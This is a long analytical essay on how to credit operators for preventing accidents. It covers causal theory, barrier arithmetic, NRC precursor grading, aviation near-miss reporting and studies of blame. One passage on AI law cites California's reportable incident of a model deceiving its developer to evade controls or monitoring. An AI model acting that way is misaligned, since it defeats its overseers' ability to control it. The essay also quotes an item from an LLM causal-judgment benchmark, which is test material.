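The catch arguably did not prevent the window from breaking, because the wall would have protected it anyway. The argument that it did is that the catcher and the wall between them kept the window safe, and the ball never reached the wall, so the credit must go to the catcher. In *Causes and Explanations*, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl quote Lewis giving both answers. John Collins, in a 2000 paper, compared the wall with a second catcher. Most people find it easier to credit the first catch in that version, because the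 second catcher might have missed.

Halpern and Pearl's theory explains why opinions differ. In their theory, something can cause an outcome even if a backup would have produced the same outcome, provided that the outcome depends on that cause in some suitable scenario where the backup is out of action. The catch therefore prevented the damage if a missing wall is a reasonable scenario to consider, but not if it is too far-fetched. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) refines this approach and ranks scenarios by how normal they are. A second catcher who drops the ball is more normal than a wall that vanishes.

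The argument that the catch prevented the window from breaking is not enough for safety decisions, because even if the catcher deserves the credit, removing the catcher would not endanger the window. A catch in front of a wall that never fails is an intervention but not a save. If the backup fails one time in ten, about one catch in ten is a save, so the backup's failure rate can replace the judgment about what is normal. That rate can be hard to estimate. For Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a missile warning in 1983, it would mean estimating what his superiors would have done.

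*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) includes a test question for language models in which a night worker puts out a small warehouse fire before the smoke reaches the sprinkler sensor. The expected answer is that the sprinklers did not prevent the damage, because they never activated. This is correct, but if the sprinklers would have put the fire out in time, the worker did not prevent the damage in the but-for sense either. Whether the worker prevented an accident then depends on whether the scorched and soaked storage room that the sprinklers would have left counts as one.

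### 900 interventions and nine saves

Suppose 1,000 false alarms reach the first of three successive layers of checks. Each layer stops 90% of the alarms that reach it, independently of the others, and any alarm that passes all three causes an accident.

| Layer | Alarms reaching it | Alarms it stops | Of these, would have passed all later layers | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 900 | 9 | 1% |
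| Second | 100 | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Third | 10 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

Suppose 1,000 false alarms pass through three layers of operators, and each layer stops 90% of the alarms that reach it. One alarm gets through and causes an accident. Without the first layer, 100 alarms would pass the second and 10 would pass the third, so the first layer prevents nine accidents. Its operators can truthfully report that they stopped 900 false alarms, and a newspaper might call these 900 saves. Only nine of them are saves in the strict sense of preventing an accident, and nobody can tell which nine. The third layer also prevents nine accidents, but it intervenes only nine times.

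The result changes if the same alarms tend to get past every layer. Suppose 800 of the alarms are so obviously false that any layer would stop them, while the other 200 are convincing, and each layer stops half of the convincing ones it sees. Each layer alone would still stop 90% of the 1,000. The first layer again stops 900, but now 25 alarms pass all three layers and 50 would pass without the first, so it has made 25 saves. In the extreme case, the same 100 alarms get past every layer, so there are 100 accidents with or without the first layer and none of its 900 interventions is a save.

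An analyst who assumed exogeneity would also go wrong in the version with 200 convincing alarms. Of the 100 alarms that the first layer let through, 25 led to accidents. The analyst would infer that a quarter of the 900 stopped alarms would also have led to accidents, making 225 saves, nine times the true number. The estimate is too high because all the alarms that the first layer missed were convincing, while most of those it stopped were obvious. The count-based formula gives the right answer, (50 − 25) / 900, or 2.8%, but it requires knowing what happens without the first layer.

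The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has data on how often backups fail together. Its handbook for analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), works through an example with three emergency diesel generators, each with a 2.7% chance of failing while running. If one has failed and the other two fail independently, the chance of losing both is about 0.07%. Shared causes, such as the same design or maintenance, add about 0.39 percentage points. Analysts are not allowed to reduce this figure on the grounds that the remaining generators later passed a test. The generators would nearly always pass even at the higher risk. People also fail from shared causes, such as relying on the same faulty display. Even WASH-1400, the first reactor safety study, did not treat human failures as independent, according to Hamza's *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*.

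### Dividing the credit

When several layers protect against the same fault, the but-for test can leave most of the benefit unassigned. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* gives an example that involves causing harm rather than preventing it, a forest fire for which a dropped match and a lightning strike would each have been enough. Under the but-for test, neither caused the fire. Schaffer, in *Overdetermining Causes*, argues that when two rocks shatter a window at once, each throw is a cause. If each layer were likewise credited with every accident it could have prevented alone, the total would exceed the number of accidents there were to prevent.

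The methods of dividing credit give different results when the layers differ in quality. Suppose the three layers are again independent, but the third stops only half of the alarms that reach it. Together they reduce accidents from 1,000 to 5.

| Layer | Alarms it stops | Marginal credit | Equal credit | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (90%) | 900 | 45 | 331⅔ | 405 |
| Second (90%) | 90 | 45 | 331⅔ | 405 |
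| Third (50%) | 5 | 5 | 331⅔ | 185 |
| Total | 995 | 95 | 995 | 995 |

A layer's marginal credit is the number of extra accidents that would happen if that layer were removed and the others stayed. It is the right measure for deciding whether to remove one layer, but not several. In the original example, with three layers at 90%, each has a marginal credit of 9. Removing one adds 9 accidents, removing a second adds another 90, and removing the last adds 900. A manager who assumed that each removal would add 9 accidents would expect 27 in total, but removing all three layers adds 999.

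Equal credit gives every layer the same share. It may suit a team bonus, or a case where nobody knows how well each layer works, but with three layers, one that never stopped anything would still get a third of the credit.

The Shapley value adds the layers one at a time in every possible order and averages how many accidents each prevents when it joins. The third layer prevents 500 accidents if it comes first, 50 if it comes second and 5 if it comes last, for an average of 185. Unlike a count of stopped alarms, this average doesn't give a layer extra credit for being at the front. It suits dividing a cost or reward among the layers according to how much each can do. It is a poor guide to deciding whether to remove a layer, since removing the third would add 5 accidents, not 185.

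### How nuclear regulators grade near misses

Nuclear regulators can rank near misses without deciding whether an intervention prevented an accident in each one. In the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, analysts review the event reports that US plants must file and estimate how close each event came to damaging the reactor core. For an event such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the conditional probability of core damage given what happened. For a broken or degraded part, they calculate how much the probability of core damage rose while the part was out of service, and the condition counts as a precursor if the increase was at least one in a million (10⁻⁶). Events of either kind are classed as "important" at 10⁻⁴ or above and "significant" at 10⁻³ or above.

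The calculation follows what the NRC calls the "failure memory approach". Analysts count every observed failure as a failure, but treat every observed success, including an operator's, as something that could have gone wrong with its usual probability. If an operator shut down a leaking pump before it destroyed itself, the analyst must include the chance that the operator would have arrived too late.

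For the three layers that each stop 90%, the rule assigns a score of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, to an alarm that the first layer stopped. An alarm that the second layer stopped scores 0.01, and one that only the third layer stopped scores 0.1. The scores measure how close each event came to an accident, and they are lower when the operators are more reliable. Finding the first layer's contribution requires calculating the score again without that layer, which raises it from 0.001 to 0.01.

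*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) covers 165 event reports that plants filed in 2024. The initial screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. The NRC identified a tenth precursor that had no event report. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, but two losses of outside power accounted for about 65% of their total risk, so the number of precursors would have been a poor measure of danger.

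One event that Hunter lists as below the threshold involved both automatic protection and human action. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valves that feed water to the steam generators had switched to manual control, which blocked their automatic response, so the operators had to reduce the flow themselves. Before they did, the excess water cooled the reactor enough to trigger an emergency injection signal, although the pressure recovered before the pumps injected anything. Analysts put the probability of core damage at 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million for this kind of event, so the event did not count as a precursor.

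The scores depend on the models behind them. The NRC has too little data on joint failures of generators and pumps that two reactors can share, so for now it multiplies its usual parameters by 0.1. Only events that plants report or inspectors find can get a score.

### The operator who could have prevented it

After an accident, people often say that the operator could have prevented it. This is also a claim about what would have happened if the operator had acted differently, and Tian and Pearl's paper includes the matching quantity, the probability of sufficiency (PS). Here it is the probability that intervening would have prevented the accident, given that the operator did not intervene and the accident happened. Under exogeneity and monotonicity,

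PS = (*a*₀ − *a*₁) / *a*₀.

For the fault that causes accidents in 10% of cases without an intervention and 1% with one, PS is 90% and PN is 9%. When an operator doesn't act and an accident follows, acting would probably have prevented it, but when an operator acts and no accident follows, there would probably have been none anyway. The probabilities differ because PS covers only cases that ended in an accident, whereas PN covers many faults that would have been harmless without an intervention. Even fair investigators would therefore find far more support for blaming operators than for crediting them.

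The claim that an operator could have prevented an accident often gets less scrutiny than the claim that an operator did prevent one. *The metaphysics of causal models* uses the example "The driver's failure to brake caused the accident", and points out that it is hard to find any concrete event that is the failure to brake. An investigator has to compare the driver with an imagined one who braked, and can easily imagine one who saw the danger early and reacted perfectly. The PS formula instead uses *a*₁, the accident rate among people who actually intervened. After the Lion Air crash, for example, critics could point to the cut-out switches that the crew had not used, but the Ethiopian Airlines crew used them and still crashed.

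The NRC handbook has a stricter standard for assuming that operators would have recovered from a failure. In general, analysts may count on a recovery only if there was enough time, a sign that something was wrong, enough staff, and a procedure or training for the task. They can make exceptions for simple actions, but must document why. The NRC wrote these conditions to keep risk estimates from relying on heroic actions by operators. An investigator could apply the same conditions before writing that a pilot or driver should have stepped in.

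## Near-miss reporting systems and what people do not report

Somebody has to record an intervention before anyone can work out whether it prevented an accident. Many industries therefore ask staff to report near misses voluntarily. The best-known reporting system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs with funding from the FAA. It grew out of a crash that happened six weeks after another airline's crew had narrowly escaped a similar accident.

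### TWA Flight 514 and the crew before it

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 diverted to Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud and turbulence. A controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 when it was about 44 nautical miles from the airport's radio beacon, without giving a minimum altitude. According to the NTSB's accident report (1975), the captain announced that 1,800 feet was "the bottom", and the first officer started down at once. The approach chart allowed that altitude only after a point called Round Hill. A few minutes later the captain noticed that the minimum before Round Hill was 3,400 feet, but after discussing it with the crew he again decided that the clearance permitted the descent. The aircraft hit a mountain at about 1,675 feet, killing everyone on board.

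In October a United Airlines crew had misread the same chart in the same way. They were at 1,800 feet before they reached Round Hill, but they missed the high ground and landed normally. They discovered the error only when they reviewed the approach afterwards. This was a near miss but not a save, because nobody corrected the error in the air.

The crew reported it. United had set up a program that January under which pilots could report safety problems anonymously and without punishment. The airline investigated and reviewed the approach with several of its pilots, who all read the chart correctly. It concluded that it did not need to recommend anything to the FAA, and reminded its crews to check altitude minimums. The pilots' correct readings were weak evidence that the chart was safe. If one pilot in 20 misread it, a group of five would all read it correctly about 77% of the time.

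Accounts differ on how far the warning went. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the incident as "shared within company only". *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), the ASRS's 20th-anniversary newsletter, says the FAA was also told. According to the NTSB's more detailed account, which is consistent with both, a United representative contacted the FAA at the Dulles tower and understood that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 nautical miles out and follow the flights on radar when they had time. Other airlines heard nothing, according to Linda Connell of NASA in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*.

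A national reporting system might have passed the United report to TWA, giving it a recent, specific case at a named airport. TWA already knew about the general problem. In 1970 it had written to the FAA that clearances without an altitude were potentially disastrous. The FAA cautioned its controllers that December and cancelled the notice six months later. The US Air Force had been raising similar questions since 1967. At the hearing on the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known pilots might misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach". The NTSB found that testimony hard to reconcile with the earlier warnings.

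The investigation also found that about half an hour before the crash, another airliner had received a clearance for the same runway that gave no altitude. Its pilot was unsure how low he could safely go, so he asked. The controller gave him the minimum altitude and offered to guide him down by radar, and he landed without trouble. The NTSB cited this as the right reaction. His question may have prevented an accident, but it is on record only because investigators reviewed how Dulles had handled other flights that day.

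### How the reporting system works

Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept unsafe conditions to themselves because they feared punishment. The FAA started a reporting program in May 1975, but it had received no reports after six months, according to AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union insisted that the FAA could not receive the reports because it also punished pilots, and proposed NASA instead. NASA began operating the system on 15 April 1976 and received about 400 reports a month in its early days. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a promise of leniency does little to encourage reporting when the reports go to the regulator.

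Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else involved in a flight can report to NASA, and limited immunity encourages them to do so. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

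Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter to clarify details. If a report points to a hazard such as a confusing taxiway sign, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, but cannot order anyone to act. The staff then return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, remove other identifying details and destroy the original. By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, according to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Fewer than 20% of reports go into the database that researchers can search, according to the FAA's *Business Rules* for the data. Reports of accidents go to the NTSB instead.

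The same features that make people willing to report also make the reports hard to check. Once the original report is gone, an outside researcher cannot match a pilot's account to flight recorder data. NASA ASRS states on its *ASRS Database Online* page that it does not verify or validate reports. According to the FAA, even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in clear-air turbulence often differ considerably from the recorded distance.

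### Why the reports cannot show how often things happen

The FAA advises against using ASRS data for distributions or trends, because reporting depends on whether people know about the system, how motivated they are to report and how serious they think the event was. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) likewise objects that voluntary reports cannot yield valid rates, because they are a nonprobability sample, meaning that nobody knows how likely a given event is to be included.

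Changes in the number of reports do not reliably show changes in danger. Reports to NASA fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because far fewer aircraft were flying. The rise from about 400 reports a month in the 1970s to 8,841 a month in 2023 is harder to interpret. Traffic grew, reporting went online, and airlines began to forward reports from their own programs, but an increase in danger would also have raised the number of reports.

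The number of reports from each group is also an unreliable measure of how many hazards that group sees. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent in 4,695 of the 8,846 reports, about 18 times as many as controllers (266) or mechanics (260).

Immunity probably skews the sample, because it helps only people who may have broken a rule. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has good reason to file within ten days, whereas a pilot who notices the autopilot about to leave that altitude and disconnects it in time has no violation to excuse. The FAA acknowledges that some people report to reduce their culpability, though it says this is becoming the exception. If the incentive still has some effect, the database will hold a larger share of operators' lapses than of the machine faults they caught.

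The narratives are still useful. Connell says that analysts have learned from them how people notice problems and recover from them, and that reporters describe what they did well as well as what they did badly. The National Research Council also saw value in such cases, and gives the example of an engine failure on take-off, which should not cause an accident if the pilot quickly does the right thing. Studying flights where the pilot did so could improve training for other pilots. A few dozen detailed accounts are enough for that purpose, whatever share of all engine failures they represent.

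In its anniversary issue, NASA ASRS calls the number of accidents it has prevented "unknowable". The reports alone can't provide that number, since they don't show what would have happened otherwise. But researchers can learn something about how much is missing by asking a group of workers to write down everything and comparing their notes with what they would normally report.

### The diary study

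Tjerk van der Schaaf and Lisette Kanse did this at the Dutch chemical plant whose operators' severity ratings were discussed under near-miss definitions. The plant was a favorable place to look because it had run a near-miss system for seven years, staff regarded the system as safe from punishment, and its roughly 200 employees filed two reports a day on average. Yet when the researchers reanalysed 50 of the reports, they found hardly any in which people described their own errors, even errors they had corrected without consequences.

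Van der Schaaf and Kanse asked the 24 operators on one of the plant's five shifts to keep a diary for 15 working days, split equally between mornings, afternoons and nights. Twenty-one took part, filling in a short form whenever they realised they had recovered from an error of their own. They described the error, what it could have led to, who discovered it and how, what they did about it and what consequences remained. They also said whether they would have reported the event to the plant's system, and explained why in their own words. The researchers kept the forms confidential from the plant.

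The operators recorded 33 recoveries and would have reported three. For five of the other 30 they gave no reason. From the answers for the remaining 25, two coders agreed on a list of 32 reasons, which they sorted independently into six categories prepared in advance. They agreed on 28 of the 32 and settled the rest by discussion. The categories, with examples from the forms where the researchers give one, were:

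- Afraid or ashamed: no operator gave this reason.
- No lessons to be learned: the confusing situation was already well known.
- Not appropriate for reporting: the system was not meant for this kind of event.
- Full recovery: "I made the mistake and recovery myself."
- No remaining consequences: the mistake had led to nothing.
- Other: the operator was too busy at the time.

The operators thought that correcting the errors had closed the matter, though their severity ratings show they knew the errors could have been as serious as the events normally reported. This surprised some of the plant's managers and safety staff, who had expected the operators to be afraid or ashamed, or to think that the errors could not have done much harm.

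The amount of damage that remained did differ. The 33 recoveries in the diaries left three minor delays, one small loss of production or quality and one minor repair. Of the 50 events from the plant's own system, 20 left minor repair costs, and in 14 the hazard lasted for a significant time before anyone corrected it. Van der Schaaf and Kanse infer that people may recover more completely from their own errors than from other failures. Another possible explanation is that people report events that leave a trace, such as a damaged valve that somebody will have to account for. In that case, a near-miss system would tend to miss the most successful recoveries, for the same reason that an accident tally misses all recoveries.

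The 21 operators recorded about one recovery per ten shifts worked. If the other crews were similar, and three crews of 24 worked each day, the plant's operators would have recovered from roughly seven or eight of their own errors a day. But the near-miss system received two reports a day of all kinds from the whole site. The diaries must also have missed errors that operators corrected without noticing or forgot before filling in a form.

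These findings rest on a small sample. Three out of 33 is 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 24%, or between three and about 50 unreported recoveries for each reported one. Even that range is too narrow, because it assumes the recoveries are independent, and some operators contributed more than one. The operators also said what they would have done, which may differ from what they do. The absence of fear is also uncertain, because three people on the shift did not take part, and an operator who was ashamed of an error might have left it out of the diary too.

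The study covered only people's own errors, which would disappear if the operators were removed, and this is its largest limitation for comparing people and machines. It shows that a trusted reporting system can miss most successful recoveries, but not that operators would be equally unlikely to report a faulty pump or controller. Blame is less of an obstacle to reporting when the machine is at fault, though "full recovery" and "no remaining consequences" would apply just as well as reasons not to report.

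### Other reasons for keeping quiet

Van der Schaaf and Kanse searched earlier research and found much advice on designing reporting systems but little on why individuals do not report incidents. The reasons they found fell into four groups: fear of discipline or embarrassment, a belief that management would do nothing, acceptance of incidents as part of the job, and the time and trouble of filling in a form. They also cite Lawton and Parker (2002), who found that health care staff were more likely to report an event if the patient had been harmed, and that near misses tended to go unreported.

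Van der Schaaf and Kanse knew of only one earlier study that had asked people for their reasons for not reporting, Sharon Clarke's *Safety culture on the UK railway network* (1998). Clarke gave train drivers 12 realistic incidents, including dangerous situations, equipment failures and other people's errors, and asked how likely they would be to report each one. Drivers could choose from six reasons for not reporting an incident: they would tell a colleague directly, it was just part of the job, they did not want to get someone else into trouble, nothing would be done about it, there was too much paperwork, or managers would take no notice. Van der Schaaf and Kanse cite Clarke among several researchers who link reporting to what workers believe about their managers' attitudes.

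Clarke's design complements the diary study because it includes equipment failures and leaves out the driver's own errors. However, its list of reasons limited what it could find. Drivers could not choose "I dealt with it", a common theme at the chemical plant, where people could answer freely. Her first option also shows that other people can still learn about an unreported event. A driver who warns the next driver about a faulty signal may prevent an accident more quickly than a form would, though nobody can count the event later.

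One of Clarke's reasons, that the incident is just part of the job, matches what pilots and controllers told NASA's researchers. At the chemical plant, Van der Schaaf and Kanse rarely heard staff describe incidents as unavoidable or just part of the work. But people have as little reason to report a problem they consider solved as one they consider normal.

Holbrook and colleagues add that aviation's reporting systems are designed to capture events that make flying less safe, so a pilot who wanted to report a success would have trouble finding the right form. They recommend that organisations encourage people to recognise and report successful behaviour. Confidentiality and immunity, the two main features of ASRS, address the fear of reporting but don't encourage reports from people who aren't afraid and see no reason to report.

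### Can a fixed ratio fill the gap?

If near misses and accidents always occurred in the same proportion, an analyst could multiply the number of accidents by a constant instead of counting near misses. The idea of a fixed ratio goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, who proposed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, arrived at a different ratio of one serious injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses.

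These ratios imply very different catch rates depending on what counts as an accident. Of Heinrich's 330 events, 329 (99.7%) cause no major injury, but only 300 (91%) cause no injury at all. Verschoor and Zitman (2019), in *Opportunities to Enhance Barrier Management Through Incident Analysis*, quote a later and much vaguer estimate by van der Schaaf, that near misses are usually thought to be one or two orders of magnitude more frequent than accidents. Ten near misses per accident would mean that 91% of dangerous events end harmlessly, and a hundred would mean 99%. None of these figures distinguishes accidents that operators prevented from accidents avoided by luck.

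A fixed ratio of near misses to accidents also assumes the answer it is supposed to provide, because the ratio is another way of writing the catch rate. Machine faults caused ten accidents in each of the made-up Worlds A and B, but operators caught 99 faults per accident in World A and only one in World B. An analyst who applied Heinrich's 300 to both worlds would predict 3,000 near misses in each and could not tell the good operators from the poor ones.

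Defenders of near-miss reporting usually rely on a weaker claim, the iceberg model, which holds that near misses and accidents have the same root causes, so studying near misses helps prevent accidents whatever the exact ratio between them. Verschoor and Zitman cite research in construction, aviation, rail, and oil and gas that found fewer injuries, including serious ones, where near-miss reporting had increased. They work for a company that sells a reporting tool, and a firm that improves its reporting may be improving other things at the same time. Still, the finding is plausible, and it counts against the fixed ratio, because if reports were a constant multiple of accidents, more reports would go with more injuries.

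James Reason, whose theory of organisational weaknesses underlies HFACS, preferred auditing management decisions to collecting near-miss reports. According to Verschoor and Zitman's summary of his 1991 paper, he argued that near-miss reports cover only the last steps in a long chain of causes, are too noisy to reveal the root of the problem, and arrive too late. Van der Schaaf agreed that a near-miss system was not enough by itself, and Verschoor and Zitman propose combining near-miss reports with audits.

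Aviation's record gives the ratios little support. The National Research Council found that changes in the rates of incidents, and even of nonfatal accidents, had not been shown to predict changes in the rate of fatal accidents. This is partly because fatal airline accidents are so rare that any link would be hard to detect. Still, a drop or rise in reported near misses is poor evidence of a change in safety. The link is likely to be closest for a single type of event that can lead to a fatal accident in a known way, such as misreading one approach chart at Dulles.

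### Near misses in the armed forces

The US military faces the same problem across several organisations. In 2024 or earlier, the Defense Department's office for safety and occupational health asked CNA, a research organisation, to examine how the services handle near misses and to recommend improvements. In its study, published in October 2025, CNA defines near misses broadly, including accidents avoided by luck as well as those that people prevented.

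CNA researchers spoke to experts on six systems, two each from the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. One Army system covers safety in general, and the other records malfunctions in parachute drops of troops or cargo. One Navy system is for bird strikes and hazard reports, and the other is for cranes. The Air Force has a general safety database and a program for reports from airmen. The researchers also consulted 13 experts from outside the Defense Department, in fields such as health care, retail and construction, and compared what information each system collects. A total for the armed forces would therefore have to combine entries from systems built for different purposes.

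Even a good record in one military service may not reach the people who need it in another. More than one service operates the Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Osprey program's managers had not actively shared information from hazard and accident reports with Osprey units in the other services. They had also held no joint conference or similar forum on the aircraft and its emergency procedures between 2020 and 2025. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2026) records that the Defense Department was working on GAO's recommendations when GAO testified to a House committee on 10 February 2026.

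The audit was about sharing safety information in general and did not measure how many near misses go unreported. But the weakness resembles the one at Dulles in 1974, when United's pilots received a warning and TWA's did not.

### What counts as an incident under AI laws

New laws on artificial intelligence require companies to report certain incidents, so whether regulators learn of averted harm depends partly on how the laws define "incident". Most define it more narrowly than international aviation rules, which include events that could have affected safety.

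California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds it lists require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth, which is reportable even if no one is hurt, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers therefore do not have to report an incident in which an engineer notices an intruder copying the weights and cuts the connection in time to prevent death or injury.

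The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a wider definition, which would have covered many near misses. It included events such as the theft of model weights or a critical failure of technical controls, even without harm, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 replaced this definition with one modelled on California's.

The EU similarly narrowed its AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's 2021 proposal included any incident that led or "might have led" to death, serious damage or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The final act covers only incidents that directly or indirectly lead to one of the harms it lists. If an operator overrides an AI system that is about to shut down part of a power grid, the event is not a serious incident under the act. Authorities may still hear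 of the fault, because a provider that learns that its high-risk system presents a risk must investigate and inform them. The EU's rules on medical devices kept the broader wording, so a device fault that a nurse catches in time can be a serious incident if it might have led to a patient's death.

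## Experiments on how people judge near misses and operators

The operators at the chemical plant mostly didn't report errors that had been corrected because they considered the matter closed. When managers, investigators or juries do learn of an event, they judge how dangerous it was and who deserves credit or blame. Psychologists study these judgments with vignettes, short written cases that differ in only one detail, such as the ending or who was in control. Their experiments help explain why accidents that operators prevent attract little attention, but do not show that people always blame the human.

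### Hindsight and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had participants read about an 1814 conflict between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. Participants who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Each group had only about 20 people. In 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated a follow-up experiment by Fischhoff, in which people had to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and found the bias again with 890 participants.

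Fischhoff's participants judged a war, not an operator, so applying hindsight bias to flights is an inference. If the bias does apply, people will think a safe landing was likely all along and the crew's actions were less necessary than they were. After a crash, they will think the warning signs were more obvious than they were.

Outcome bias affects how people rate the decision itself. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave 20 undergraduates 15 medical cases, some of which differed only in whether the treatment worked. The students rated the same decision higher when it ended well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of one case. In it, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65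 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The versions differed in whether he or his physician decided to go ahead, and in whether the operation succeeded.

On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, and the patient's decision 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps are about 1.1 and 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Yet participants learned nothing new about the decision from the failure, because they already knew the risk. On the figures given, the operation was a reasonable choice, since it offered an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 further years of life, compared with 10 without it.

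Even participants who said that outcomes should not count gave lower ratings after a failure. But the average answer in every group was that outcomes should count, so many participants were applying a standard they believed in. That standard is more defensible outside the laboratory, because an investigator who does not know how risky a decision was can learn something from its failure.

Outcome bias does not by itself lead people to deny credit to operators who prevent accidents. Aiyer and colleagues predicted that people would hold the decision-maker more responsible after a failure, but participants assigned more responsibility after a success. An operator whose action visibly ended well should therefore get credit, perhaps even when the action was unnecessary. But people first have to see that there was something to prevent.

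### Near misses that look like successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure. Dillon and Tinsley call this a missed opportunity for learning, because nobody holds the manager to account for a decision that only luck kept from causing a failure.

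In the experiment's near misses, chance averted the failure rather than an operator, so they are not saves. Someone who counts a lucky escape as a success has no reason to look for the fault behind it. The same may be true when an operator has stopped the fault, but the experiment did not include that case.

In further studies, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew of an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Surviving a hazard is some evidence that it is less deadly than one thought, which could make the riskier choice reasonable. They examined that explanation and concluded that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

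Later experiments showed that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, asked why people are often unprepared for hazards they know about, such as hurricanes. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, describes the resulting distinction between "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. People who see a near miss as a disaster that the system withstood, the resilient interpretation, take fewer precautions the next time. Those who see it as a disaster that almost happened, the vulnerable interpretation, take more precautions than people with the resilient one.

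Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, used a hypothetical hurricane to test how different kinds of near misses affect people's decisions. Participants who read about an earlier near miss that did no harm were less likely to protect themselves than those who read about no near miss or about one with obvious harm. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic but didn't change their general willingness to take risks. Expertise may not remove the effect, since related studies of floods and hurricanes found it in professional risk experts as well as the public, according to a press release on Newswise.

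Evidence from a real storm is less clear. In July 1996 Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina after some residents had evacuated, and Hurricane Fran threatened the coast later that summer. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the earlier false alarm was only a minor factor in people's decisions about Fran, as Dillon acknowledges. People in a vignette study, by contrast, say what they would do, and they base their answers on little besides the facts the researcher supplies.

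The experiments suggest that the wording of a report matters. If the first Lion Air captain's account had begun with the aircraft diving against the crew's commands, it might have alarmed the duty manager more. Nobody has tested this with airline managers, though.

### Blaming the driver or the car

Awad et al. (2020) ran five experiments on how people divide blame between human and machine when a partly automated car kills a pedestrian. In each invented crash, a primary driver drove the car and a secondary driver was supposed to correct the primary driver's errors. In some versions a human drove and the machine monitored, and in others the roles were reversed.

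The researchers compared two kinds of failure. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver steers into a pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver heads for a pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing, so both make a mistake. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 on blame and, in the first three experiments, also on how much that driver caused the death.

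After a bad intervention, people mainly blamed whoever had made the mistake. In the first experiment, with 786 participants, that driver's rating was about 64 points higher than the other's. Whether the driver was human or machine made no reliable difference. After a missed intervention, when both were at fault, people blamed the human more:

| Experiment | Participants in the analysis | Extra blame for the human, in points |
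|---|---|---|
| 1. Short vignettes | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Short vignettes | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Mock newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Mock newspaper articles, national sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The gap is consistently in the same direction, but its size varies. In the fifth experiment, which represents the US public best, it was 2.6 points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 4), and the machine still received about 66 points out of 100. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may let manufacturers off too lightly and that federal safety rules may therefore be necessary. Such a small gap is weak support for that warning, though a small bias could still decide a close case.

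Other researchers have found that people judge machines more harshly than humans. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), compared an automated car with a human driver who made a mistake in the same situation. People took the difficulty into account, but they blamed the automated car more whether the situation was harder for a machine or for a human. Liu and Du, in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), found that when a driver and automation shared control of a car, people judged a crash caused by the automation more severely than one caused by the driver.

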